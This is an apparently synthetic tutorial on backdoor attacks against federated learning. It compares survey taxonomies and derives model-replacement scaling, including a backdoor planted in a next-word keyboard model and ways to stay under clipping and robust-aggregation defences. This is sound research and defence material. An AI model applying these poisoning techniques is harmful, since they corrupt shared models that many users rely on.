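# Data-to-Model, Model-to-Model and Composite Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning

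## How federated training works and where an attacker can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the people or organisations who hold it. A central server sends a model to many participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called its update, and the server combines the updates into the next shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes their passwords. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, reported that Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13. They also distinguished "cross-device"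 training, with up to ten billion phones or other gadgets, from "cross-silo" training, with perhaps 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks.

In federated training, the server cannot inspect the clients' training data because it never receives it, and among millions of phones, attackers will control some. An attacker can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen kind of input triggers while the model otherwise works as usual. The attacker can reach the shared model by the data route, which means changing what a client trains on, or by the update route, which means changing the client's training procedure, weights or update. In *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) call attacks that use only the data route data-to-model, attacks that use only the update route model-to-model, and attacks that use both composite.

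### One round of training

Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in five steps. The server samples some of the currently eligible clients (for a phone, eligible might mean idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi). The sampled clients download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its local data and computes an update. The server collects and combines the updates, sometimes dropping clients that are too slow. It then applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round. On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million or more, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. Most devices take part once, if at all, so an attacker who controls only one device will probably submit at most one update.

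The client trains by ordinary gradient descent. It splits its examples into batches, and for each batch $b$ it replaces its weights $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are; $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest; and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The client may go through its data several times before it returns anything.

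The server's rule for combining updates is its aggregation rule. The standard one is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. With weights that depend on how much data each client has, it reads:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{N_t}\, u_i, \qquad u_i = w_i - w_t, \qquad N_t = \sum_{i \in S_t} n_i$$

The symbol $w_t$ stands for the weights of the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients in that round, $w_i$ for the weights that client $i$ returns, and $u_i$ for its update. The number $n_i$ is how many training examples client $i$ reports, and $N_t$ is the total over the sampled clients. Many papers on attacks use equal weights instead, with $m$ the number of clients in the round:

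$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_t} u_i$$

The reason given in *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, is that a malicious client can exaggerate its sample count if that count sets its weight. Suppose ten clients hold 100 photographs each, so each has a tenth of the weight. If one of them claims 9,100, the total becomes 10,000 and that client has 91% of the weight. Dao and colleagues also found that some attack papers use one version of FedAvg and some use the other, so success rates from different papers are not always measured on the same system.

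*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) adds another parameter, a server learning rate that sets how far the global model moves towards the clients' average in each round. With the paper's settings, the model moves a tenth of the way in the image experiments and the whole way in the word-prediction experiments.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks produces a useful model by training two digit-recognition networks, each on 600 different images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. Federated training starts every client in a round from the same $w_t$, which is presumably why averaging works. This also means that a malicious client receives a fresh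 copy of the model it is trying to corrupt.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen output for inputs that carry a trigger, and the normal output for the rest. In an example that Bagdasaryan and colleagues built from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker wants the shared classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds. The stripe is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and the classifier should still label plain cars as cars. The attacker doesn't have to edit the photograph, because the stripe is already on the car. Other attacks use an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker stamps onto any picture.

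Their text example is a model that suggests the next word as a user types. When the user types the trigger phrase "pasta from Astoria is", the backdoored model suggests "delicious", which in effect lets the attacker advertise through the keyboard's suggestions.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor has taken. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR), as Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) define it in *SoK*, is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class:

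$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f_w(x \oplus g) = y^* \;\middle|\; y \neq y^* \,\right]$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $x$ is a test input whose true class is $y$, $x \oplus g$ is the same input with the trigger $g$ added, and $y^*$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq y^*$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. A tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10 are birds, so if the target class is bird and those pictures are counted, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% by classifying them correctly.

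With no attacker present, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor guessed 19.3% of next words correctly, so a clean accuracy of 19% is normal for that task. Their success rate for cars with racing stripes is based on only three cars. CIFAR-10 contains 21 such cars, and the attacker trained on 18 of them. The experimenters measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the remaining three.

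Avent and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it merely makes the model worse. An operator who tracks overall accuracy has a fair chance of noticing such an attack, but is less likely to notice a good backdoor, because it leaves overall accuracy unchanged. Avent and colleagues also observe that the two can overlap. If every test input happens to contain the trigger, the attacker has unintentionally built an untargeted attack.

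The word "Byzantine" causes some confusion because it has two senses. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) reserves "byzantine attack" for attacks that degrade performance. In the older sense, which Avent and colleagues take from distributed computing, a Byzantine client is one that can send the server any values, including values that plant a backdoor.

### What a malicious client controls

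Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker with full control of one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses the training inputs and labels and sets the training procedure, including the objective (the loss that the client tries to minimise), the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It can also alter the finished weights before returning them, and it can change any of these choices between rounds. Xie and colleagues add the reported sample count to the list of things the attacker controls, and describe an attack that only misreports this count. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or the training of honest clients, and it cannot choose the rounds in which the server samples it.

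| What the client controls | Example of misuse | What a server that receives readable updates can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | Labelling striped cars as birds | Nothing directly |
| Training objective and settings | Minimising a different loss from the prescribed one | Nothing directly |
| Returned weights | Enlarging the update before sending it | The whole update |
| Reported sample count | Claiming 9,100 photographs instead of 100 | The claim, but not the photographs |

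Corrupt data and a corrupt objective therefore reach the server only as numbers in an update, often millions of them, with no record of how the client produced them. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that existing frameworks did not verify whether clients had trained correctly. Google's production design, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), uses Android's remote attestation to vet devices without identifying their users. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes a more extensive check, in which a recorder inside trusted hardware on each client would log the training run and the operator would verify the log before accepting the update. If that works as designed, it should catch a client that replaces the prescribed training code with its own, but presumably not one that runs the prescribed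 code faithfully on mislabelled photographs.

### Why honest updates look unlike one another

Avent and colleagues list five ways clients' data can differ. People write the same word with a different slant. Some labels are common in one place and absent in another, as with kangaroos, which live in Australia and in zoos. One label can cover things that look different, since parked cars are covered in snow in winter in only some parts of the United States. The same input can deserve different labels, as when two people would finish the same sentence differently. Some clients also have far more data than others. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity, or non-IID data, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution.

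A client's update is the change that training on its own data made to the weights, so clients with different data send different updates. Repeated passes over a small dataset widen these differences, because the local model begins to overfit. The server therefore cannot treat an unusual update as proof of an attack. If it discards every update that lies far from the rest, it loses what it could learn from people with unusual photographs or uncommon turns of phrase, and learning from such people was much of the reason for training on phones. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced averaging with a median-based rule in 2018, the accuracy of their word predictor fell from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. That is a large loss, though it comes from one model on one dataset.

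Heterogeneity can occasionally help the defender. Xie and colleagues describe a defence based on the observation that malicious clients with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do.

### What secure aggregation hides

Updates leak information about the data behind them. In a next-word model, some weights typically correspond to a single vocabulary word and change only if the client typed that word, so anyone who can read the update can tell which words the client typed. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) proposed preventing this leak with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

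In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana holds 4, Ben 7 and Cleo 1. Ana and Ben agree on 20, Cleo and Ana on 3, and Ben and Cleo on 8, and the first person named in each pair adds the mask. Ana sends 4 + 20 − 3 = 21, Ben sends 7 − 20 + 8 = −5, and Cleo sends 1 + 3 − 8 = −4. The server adds these and gets the true total, 12, because the masks cancel. The real protocol masks whole vectors of weights, uses modular arithmetic so that each masked value looks uniformly random, and has additional steps to handle clients that drop out partway through.

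FedAvg needs only the sum of the clients' sample counts and the sum of their updates, each multiplied by that client's count. Secure aggregation can compute both sums if each client applies its own weight before masking its update. The server then never learns how many samples any one client claimed.

The protocol protects clients from a curious server but does not protect the model from clients, and Bonawitz and colleagues assume in all three of their threat models that users follow the rules. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a more efficient protocol, still promises that the server learns only the aggregate. *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges that a server that cannot see individual updates has limited means of detecting Byzantine behaviour. Evaluations of defences often set this difficulty aside. Dao and colleagues, for instance, assume that the server has a full view of unencoded updates.

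### Families of defence

Most defences on the server's side belong to one of four broad families:

- Filtering looks for suspicious updates and discards them before the server averages the rest.
- Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as a median, on which outlying updates have less effect.
- Clipping with noise shrinks every update that exceeds a size limit and adds random noise to the result.
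- Repair works on the finished model, for example by removing internal units that stay inactive on clean data.

Filters and median-type rules have to compare individual updates, which standard secure aggregation prevents. Removing inactive units requires clean examples that resemble the clients' data. A federated learning server usually has none, and the benchmark of Dao and colleagues assumes this.

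## How surveys classify the attacks

Whether each of these defences works depends on the attack, and researchers classify the attacks differently. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), several clients each train on one piece of a trigger. Dao and colleagues class it as data poisoning, while Xie and colleagues list it among the attacks that corrupt both data and updates. Anyone comparing two papers' claims about a defence therefore needs to check whether the researchers disagree about the attack itself or only about its name.

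### Four classes, by source and target

Xie and colleagues name each class after its source, which the attacker tampers with or reads, and its target, which the attack harms. The table splits each of their short definitions into the attacker's action and goal.

| Class | What the attacker does | What the attacker wants | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-model | Tampers with the data alone | To degrade the model's performance | Label flipping |
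| Model-to-model | Tampers with updates | To stop training from converging | Byzantine attack |
| Model-to-data | Intercepts updates | To infer private information about the data | Gradient leakage |
| Composite | Tampers with both data and updates | To manipulate the model's behaviour | Backdoor injection |

Label flipping is one of the simplest attacks. The attacker relabels photographs of cars as planes, for example, then trains on them as usual, and the resulting update teaches the shared model to make the same mistake. Xie and colleagues (2023) described an experiment in which 4% of clients flipped labels in an undefended system learning to recognise pictures of clothes. Recall on the attacked class, the share of its true members that the model recognised, fell by 10%.

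A typical model-to-model attacker does not alter the training data. In sign flipping, for example, the client computes the correct gradient and then reverses its sign, so that its contribution raises the loss instead of lowering it. Cruder attackers send random noise or the same number in every coordinate.

In a composite attack, the client adds a trigger to some of its images, trains on them together with clean ones, and tampers with the resulting update. The poisoned data defines the backdoor, which the altered update then delivers to the global model. Model-to-data attacks are different because they threaten the clients' privacy and don't change the model's behaviour.

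Xie and colleagues also claim that composite attacks "tend to be stealthier and more destructive" than attacks by a single route, because the attacker controls the updates as well. Having both routes cannot make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can always decline to use one. But their account of the early composite attacks suggests that using both routes does not always make an attack stealthy. Those attackers enlarged their updates, which made the updates statistically unlike honest ones and easy for a robust aggregation rule to identify. Later attackers kept their updates within bounds for this reason. The claim may well hold for the later attacks, but Xie and colleagues infer it from what the attacker controls and do not compare the two kinds of attack directly.

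### Route and aim are separate questions

Three of the four classes target the model, so the target only separates them from the privacy attacks. Data-to-model, model-to-model and composite attacks differ from one another in their source, or route. But the definitions also pair each route with an aim: attacks through data aim to degrade performance, attacks through updates aim to prevent convergence, and attacks that combine the two aim to insert backdoors.

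An attack's route and aim need not follow these pairings. A backdoor planted only by poisoning data is data-to-model by route but composite by aim. Similarly, one planted only through the weights is model-to-model by route but composite by aim.

Every combination of three routes and three aims has an example. The examples below come from Xie and colleagues, except CollaPois, which appears in the survey by Lian and colleagues.

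| Route | Make the model worse | Change particular outputs without a trigger | Plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | AT²FT | Label flipping | Edge-case attack |
| Updates alone | Sign flipping | PipAttack | CollaPois |
| Both | Accumulative poisoning | Boosted label flipping | Model replacement |

Some of these names need explaining:

- AT²FT alters training samples, without changing their labels, so as to raise the model's loss on clean data.
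- The edge-case attack mislabels rare but genuine inputs.
- PipAttack makes a recommendation system show chosen items to more users.
- In CollaPois, the attackers share a model that already contains a backdoor and use it to coordinate their updates.
- Accumulative poisoning keeps test performance good while it prepares the model for a sudden collapse.
- Boosted label flipping enlarges the update that the client gets from training on flipped labels.
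- Model replacement enlarges a backdoored update until the averaged model roughly equals the attacker's.

Xie and colleagues classify attacks by route rather than by goal, as two attacks on recommendation systems show. In both, the attacker wants to control what the system recommends. In the first, which they class as data-to-model, malicious clients train on fake ratings so that the system shows specified ratings to specified users. In the second, PipAttack, which they class as model-to-model, malicious clients forge the items' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent items in the model, so that a chosen item resembles popular ones.

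Some attacks in the surveys have aims that the surveys' definitions don't mention. A free-rider wants the finished model without doing the work, so it sends back the model it received, perhaps with a little noise added. The surveys classify this as model-to-model, although the free-rider isn't trying to stop the model from converging. In a covert-channel attack, one client uses the shared model to send messages to another. The sender trains or doesn't train on a slightly altered example, depending on the bit it wants to send, and the receiver works out the bit from how the next shared model classifies that example. The surveys classify this as data-to-model, although the sender gains nothing from a worse model.

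It therefore makes sense to treat the route as the definition and the aim as a description of what attackers using that route usually want. A backdoor planted through data alone is then a data-to-model attack, and one planted through updates alone is a model-to-model attack. The route also matters more to someone assessing a threat, because it determines what the attacker has to control. Mislabelling photographs requires access to whatever produces a client's training data. Tampering with an update requires control of the client's software, or of the update after the software has produced it.

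### Entries on the border

Some attacks are still hard to classify by route. Xie and colleagues list the edge-case attack twice, once as data-to-model and once as composite. The data-to-model version uses only unusual samples with the wrong labels. They report that it works best when the attacker holds most of the samples of that kind, and that honest updates erase it when honest clients hold more of them. The composite version trains on the same data with projected gradient descent, which keeps the malicious model within a set distance of a reference model.

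The two entries are consistent because the clients in the second version do something that the clients in the first do not. The class of "the edge-case attack" therefore depends on the version. Similarly, an attack designed to mislead median-type aggregation rules is model-to-model if the attacker only forges updates, and composite if the attacker also poisons data.

A false sample count is harder to place. Xie and colleagues file it under data-to-model, with "client dataset size" as the poisoned data. No example in the dataset has changed, however. The arithmetic makes the lie look more like tampering with an update. Suppose client $j$ holds $n_j$ of the $N$ examples in a round and reports $c$ times as many as it has. Under weighted FedAvg, its weight becomes

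$$\frac{c\,n_j}{N+(c-1)\,n_j} \;=\; \frac{n_j}{N}\cdot\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\frac{cN}{N+(c-1)\,n_j}$$

The client therefore makes the same contribution as if it had reported its true count and multiplied its update by $\lambda$. In the earlier example, where the client claimed 9,100 photographs instead of 100, $c = 91$ and $\lambda = 9.1$. The false count also cuts the honest clients' combined weight from 90% to 9%, whereas enlarging the update leaves it at 90%.

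The two attacks also require different defenses. A server that measures the size of updates could notice one that is 9.1 times too large, but a client that reports a false count sends an update of ordinary size. Weighting clients equally makes the count irrelevant but does nothing about enlarged updates.

A client that lies about how many photographs it has is probably best described as falsifying the information it sends along with its update, since it alters neither its training examples nor the update itself. One could still defend the original classification, because a client could get the same weight by attacking only its data. If it made 90 extra copies of each photograph, it could honestly report 9,100, though its update would also change because each pass over the data would involve more steps.

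Classification is also confusing when the attacker reads the model but tampers only with data. Xie and colleagues describe data-to-model attacks as black-box, meaning that the attacker needs no access to weights or updates. Yet they include PoisonGAN, in which the attacker uses the shared model to train an image generator. Once the model classifies the generated images as the class under attack, the attacker mislabels them and trains on them. Another attack in the category uses the model to find the wrong label it would learn most easily. Both attacks require access to the weights but change only the training data, so they are still data-to-model attacks, and the black-box description fits only the simpler attacks in the category. Any client selected for a round has access to the weights anyway.

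Lastly, an attacker can interfere with the training itself. One of the early composite attacks adds a loss term that penalises the client's update for being too far from the previous round's average honest update. This attack is hard to classify because the penalty is not part of the data and the client does not edit the update after training. Dao and colleagues count manipulation of the training algorithm as model poisoning. A sharp division between the two classes needs some such rule, because otherwise an attacker could move from one class to the other by building a restriction into training instead of applying it afterwards.

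### Two layers instead of three classes

Dao and colleagues have no composite class. They divide backdoor attacks into data-based and model-based poisoning. In data-based poisoning, the client puts triggers into some of its training samples and changes their labels. They subdivide it by the kind of trigger:

- A fixed pattern stays the same for all attackers and all rounds.
- A dynamic pattern is one that the attackers optimise against the current model.
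- A distributed pattern comes in pieces, one for each attacker.
- An edge case is a rare kind of input.

Model-based poisoning covers everything the attacker does to the training algorithm, the parameters or the update, "either instead of or in addition to data poisoning". It is divided by purpose into techniques that make a backdoor stronger or longer-lasting and techniques that help it evade defences.

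The phrase "in addition to" means that the two categories overlap. One covers what the model should learn, and the other covers how the attacker gets that behavior into the shared model. Dao and colleagues call the model-based techniques trigger-independent, so an experimenter can in principle combine any of them with any trigger. Xie and colleagues call an attack composite when it combines techniques from both categories.

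Dao and colleagues' benchmark software has the same structure. Every malicious client has a component that poisons data, and some kinds add a model-based technique. So although the words "instead of" allow for a backdoor with no poisoned data, every attacker in the software starts with poisoned data.

They define data-based poisoning as clients poisoning their data before local training begins. In their experiments, however, the attacker poisons a fixed share of every batch during training, which they call online poisoning. This attacker has more control than the data route requires, since someone who could only edit the photographs on a phone could not choose how the training program composes its batches. Such a person could get about the same mixture on average by poisoning the same share of the whole dataset, so the difference is probably small in practice.

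### Coding the route by itself

Lian and colleagues avoid mixing route with aim by considering only attacks with the same aim, in which several clients cooperate to plant a backdoor. They record the route in one column, using D for poisoning local data, U for manipulating the returned updates, and D+U for both. Other columns record what the attackers divide among themselves, how they come to take part in a round, and how long the experimenters kept measuring after the attack stopped.

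Of the 19 studies, 12 are coded D, six are coded D+U, and only CollaPois is coded U. Lian and colleagues looked for coordinated attacks and left out those that need only one client, so these counts don't refute the idea that backdoors in general typically combine the two routes. Most of the attacks they found split up a trigger, which is done in the data.

The update half of the composite attack varies widely across the six D+U studies. In one, the attackers split a trigger, then rotate and rescale their updates. In another, called CoBA, they share a single optimised trigger and train under a constraint on the malicious models. In a third, they adjust the updates jointly so that each becomes smaller while their sum stays the same. These differences are hard to infer from the D+U code alone, yet they might cause a defence that measures the size of each update to respond very differently to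 the attacks.

Of the attacks in either survey, CollaPois comes closest to planting a backdoor through updates alone. However, its attackers share a backdoored model, and such models are usually made by training on triggered examples. If the attackers made theirs this way, the attack used poisoned data, though that data was never in a client's training set in the federated system. Whether the attack is U or D+U then depends on whether preparations count. Counting them would leave hardly any backdoors under U, so the code is more informative if it describes only what the clients do during federated training.

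### Classifying by capability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning in general. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), treats the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions. The objective can be an availability breakdown (making the system useless to others), an integrity violation (making it produce the outputs the attacker wants) or a privacy compromise. The capabilities include control of training data, the model, test inputs and source code. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box.

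In these terms, a data poisoner controls a subset of the training data, and a model poisoner controls the model and its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues count sending malicious updates in federated learning as a form of model control. Because the objective is a separate dimension, model poisoning can appear under both availability and integrity, which resolves the question raised by the four-part scheme. An attacker who flips the signs of updates and one who plants a backdoor through the weights both poison the model, but they have different objectives. This scheme also has no composite class, but none is necessary because an attacker can have two capabilities.

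Vassilev and colleagues use "backdoor" both for an attack on the data and for a result that attackers can reach in several ways. In the attack they call "backdoor poisoning", the attacker adds a pattern to training samples and later to test inputs. They call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. But they also write that model poisoning can result in a backdoor, and that an attacker who controls the source code can plant one.

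Taken literally, the description of backdoor poisoning also excludes some well-known federated backdoors, because it requires the attacker to control test data. Racing stripes and edge cases both occur naturally, so an attacker who uses them as triggers need not alter any test input. Vassilev and colleagues have a neighbouring category, targeted poisoning, for attacks on a few chosen samples, but it does not fit well with an attack on every car with racing stripes.

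A scheme based on capabilities can describe weaker versions of the data route. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label if the attacker can alter training samples but cannot control their labels. A scheme with one class for data would group this attacker with one who can relabel everything.

### What the server can tell

All these schemes classify attacks by what the attacker does, but the server receives only the resulting update. A client that controls its own messages could send any update that poisoned data would have produced, without poisoning any data. It is much harder to determine whether a given malicious update could have come from poisoned data.

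This limits how neatly defences can be matched to classes. Xie and colleagues sort defences by the attack they are meant to stop:

- Under data-to-model they put FoolsGold, the defence mentioned earlier that looks for updates that are too much alike.
- Under model-to-model they put medians, trimmed means and Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours.
- Under composite they put clipping with noise, pruning, and several combinations of clustering and clipping.

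These headings mostly reflect the attacks each defence's inventors had in mind. FoolsGold, for instance, comes from a study of label flipping, but it compares updates and has no access to labels. Xie and colleagues point out that data-to-model attacks also change the updates, so an operator can consider using the other defences against them too. They add that many studies of composite attacks also test Krum.

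### Six attacks under four schemes

The next table classifies six attacks under each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from the scheme's definitions. The researchers made the other placements themselves.

| Attack | Xie and colleagues | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Data-to-model | Outside the scheme (no backdoor)* | Outside the scheme (no backdoor)* | Data poisoning* |
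| Sign flipping | Model-to-model | Outside the scheme (no backdoor)* | Outside the scheme (no backdoor)* | Model poisoning, for availability* |
| Edge-case attack, data only | Data-to-model | Data-based | D* | Data poisoning, for integrity* |
| Edge-case attack with a bounded update | Composite | Data-based and model-based together | D+U* | Data and model poisoning, for integrity* |
| Distributed backdoor attack | Composite | Data-based | D | Backdoor poisoning, with model poisoning if attackers enlarge their updates* |
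| CollaPois | Model-to-model* | Model-based* | U | Model poisoning, for integrity* |

Most of the differences in the table are in terminology. "Data-to-model", "data-based", "D" and "data poisoning" all describe the edge-case attacker who only mislabels samples. "Composite", "D+U" and a combination of the two layers also mean the same thing. The first two rows have gaps only because two of the schemes cover just backdoors.

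The papers disagree about how to classify the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) because they describe different versions of it. Dao and colleagues mention that the original experiments used two forms. In the multi-shot form, the attackers take part in round after round. In the single-shot form, an attacker takes part once and enlarges its update to compensate. When Xie and colleagues call the attack composite, they describe attackers who enlarge their updates. Lian and colleagues describe the standard version as one in which each client poisons its data with its own piece of the trigger, and they treat a version with enlarged updates as a separate setting. Each group's label is correct for the attack it describes. But a defence that catches oversized updates could do well against one form and badly against the other, so readers of a paper that reports only "tested against DBA" cannot tell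 which result to expect.

Surveys also differ in how they use "model poisoning". Dao and colleagues include attacks that also poison the data. The similar-sounding model-to-model class of Xie and colleagues excludes those attacks and consists largely of attempts to stop the model from learning. A rule that defeats sign flipping has therefore passed a test against "model poisoning" in one common sense, but its inventors may never have tested it against a backdoor.

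## Why averaging weakens poisoned data and what altering the update adds

An attacker who takes part in a single round enlarges its update because averaging would otherwise shrink the backdoor to almost nothing. In plain data poisoning, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the "naive approach", the attacker trains on a mix of backdoored and correctly labelled examples and returns the result. Its copy of the model learns the backdoor well, but the server then averages that copy with many honest ones, which cancels most of the change, and later rounds remove the rest. Averaging is the obstacle, since the same attack works immediately in an older kind of distributed training where the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model.

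### Deriving model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues start from a version of the averaging formula that includes the server's learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

Here $n$ is the total number of participants, $m$ is the number who take part in this round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate (earlier, $\eta$ was the client's learning rate). If $\eta = n/m$, the fraction in front of the sum is $1/m$, and the rule is FedAvg with equal weights.

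Suppose that client $m$ is malicious and has trained a backdoored model $X$. It wants the next global model to be $X$. Putting $X$ in place of $w_{t+1}$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$u_m = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} u_i$$

The attacker can compute the first term if it knows $n$ and $\eta$, since the server sent it $w_t$ and it made $X$ itself. It can't compute the second term, because it doesn't see the honest updates. But near the end of training this term should be small. By then the global model has learned what the clients have in common, and their updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of their own data. These point in different directions and roughly cancel. Dropping the sum leaves

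$$u_m \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t)$$

In model replacement, the attacker therefore trains its model, subtracts the global model, and multiplies the difference by $n/\eta$. The image experiments used $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, so the factor was 100. Ten clients took part in each round, so a factor of 10 offset the averaging, and the other factor of 10 offset the server's moving only a tenth of the way towards the average.

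### What the derivation assumes

Substituting the approximate update back into the averaging formula shows how much depends on the cancellation:

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} u_i$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the step that the honest clients would have contributed anyway. Early in training, when all the clients are still learning the same common words or shapes, the honest updates do not cancel out. The backdoor still enters the global model, but the honest step is larger and may overwrite some of it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those inserted near the end of training tended to stay.

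Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, derived the same attack for a simpler system in which all $N$ clients take part in every round with equal weight, so the factor is $N$. In their experiments, the honest updates did not cancel out. The researchers replaced $N$ with an adjustable factor between 1 and $N$ and found that it had to be higher when the clients' data were more alike. A likely reason is that clients with similar data push the model in similar directions, so their updates add up to a larger sum that the attacker must overcome.

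The derivation also assumes that the server averages the updates and puts no limit on any one of them. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, so a single enormous value has no more effect than one slightly above the rest. Krum selects one submitted model, so scaling is pointless and the attacker only has to get its model selected. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task easier, because Krum tends to favour models close to the current global one.

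The scaling also assumes a single attacker per round that knows $n$ and $\eta$. If two attackers send full-sized updates in the same round, the global model moves by $2(X - w_t)$ and overshoots $X$, so colluding attackers have to divide one update between them. An attacker that doesn't know $n$ and $\eta$ has to find a workable scaling factor by trial and error. A factor that is somewhat too small can still work, since a partial replacement can carry a working backdoor.

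Lastly, $X$ has to be a good model, because it replaces the whole global model. For a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to give the attacker 20,000 ordinary images. With fewer, the attacker's model overfitted and classified most images as birds. Submitting that model would have ruined the global model for everyone, and the operator would presumably have noticed.

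### Ten clients and one attacker

Suppose ten clients, one of them an attacker, have equal weight, and the server replaces its model with the average of theirs. Let 0 stand for a model without the backdoor and 1 for the attacker's model, and suppose for now that the nine honest clients do not move the model along the line between these two models.

| What happens to the malicious update | Size when averaged | Shift in the global model |
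|---|---|---|
| The attacker trains on poisoned data and returns the result | 1 | 0.1 |
| The attacker multiplies it by ten | 10 | 1 |
| The attacker multiplies it by ten and the server clips it to 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The attacker multiplies it by ten and the server clips it to 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

With a limit of 1, clipping reduces the attacker's effect to what it would have been with poisoned data alone. But the server has to set the limit high enough for honest updates too. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), a study of how long backdoors last, used the lowest limit that did not interfere with training. If honest updates in the example were often as large as 3, the server would have to allow 3, and the attacker could triple its effect without exceeding the limit.

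Repetition can do some of the work of scaling. Suppose the attacker joins every round and never enlarges its update. Each time, it starts from the current global model and trains all the way to 1, so that with a shift of $b_k$ after $k$ rounds, its next update is $1 - b_k$. The server takes a tenth of that:

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \tfrac{1}{10}(1 - b_k), \qquad b_k = 1 - 0.9^k$$

The shift is 0.1 after one round, 0.19 after two, about 0.65 after ten and above 0.9 after 22. Poisoned data alone can therefore plant a backdoor, given enough rounds and if nothing counteracts the shift.

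Repetition works best when training on the honest clients' data has little effect on how the model responds to the trigger. If the honest clients also have correctly labelled photographs of striped cars, their training might bring the shift in their own copies back to 0 in every round. The average of nine 0s and one 1 is 0.1, so the shift would stay at 0.1 however long the attacker persisted.

Most attackers cannot join every round either. Suppose that honest training removes 5% of the shift in each round without an attacker. After 14 such rounds, about half of the shift would remain ($0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$). If an attacker used only data and took part in every tenth round, the shift would level off at about 0.23 just after each attack and fall to about 0.15 before the next. Xie and colleagues report a similar problem for label flipping, whose effects honest updates can quickly erase when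 the server selects no malicious clients.

These numbers measure how far the model has moved, not the attack success rate. A shift of 0.65 might produce a backdoor that works nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the shape of the loss between the two models.

### Three jobs for the altered update

The example separates three things an attacker can gain by altering its update: the backdoor can survive averaging, pass inspection, and outlast later honest training. Attackers often want all three, but a change that helps with one can hurt another.

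Scaling mainly helps the backdoor survive averaging, but it also helps it last longer under later honest training. At a loss of 5% a round, a shift of 1 takes about 45 rounds to fall to 0.1, which is where the unscaled backdoor began. Scaling doesn't slow the rate of loss, though, and it makes the update easier to detect, because one ten times its natural size stands out to any server that can measure it.

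A change in the global model's performance can also reveal model replacement. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) write in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* that the attack often causes noticeable shifts, which a server could detect by watching for abrupt changes from one round to the next. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, reported that their single-round attack left accuracy on the main task unaffected. Both can be right, since the size of the shift depends on how good the attacker's model is. The check is still useful because it needs only the global model, so it remains possible under secure aggregation.

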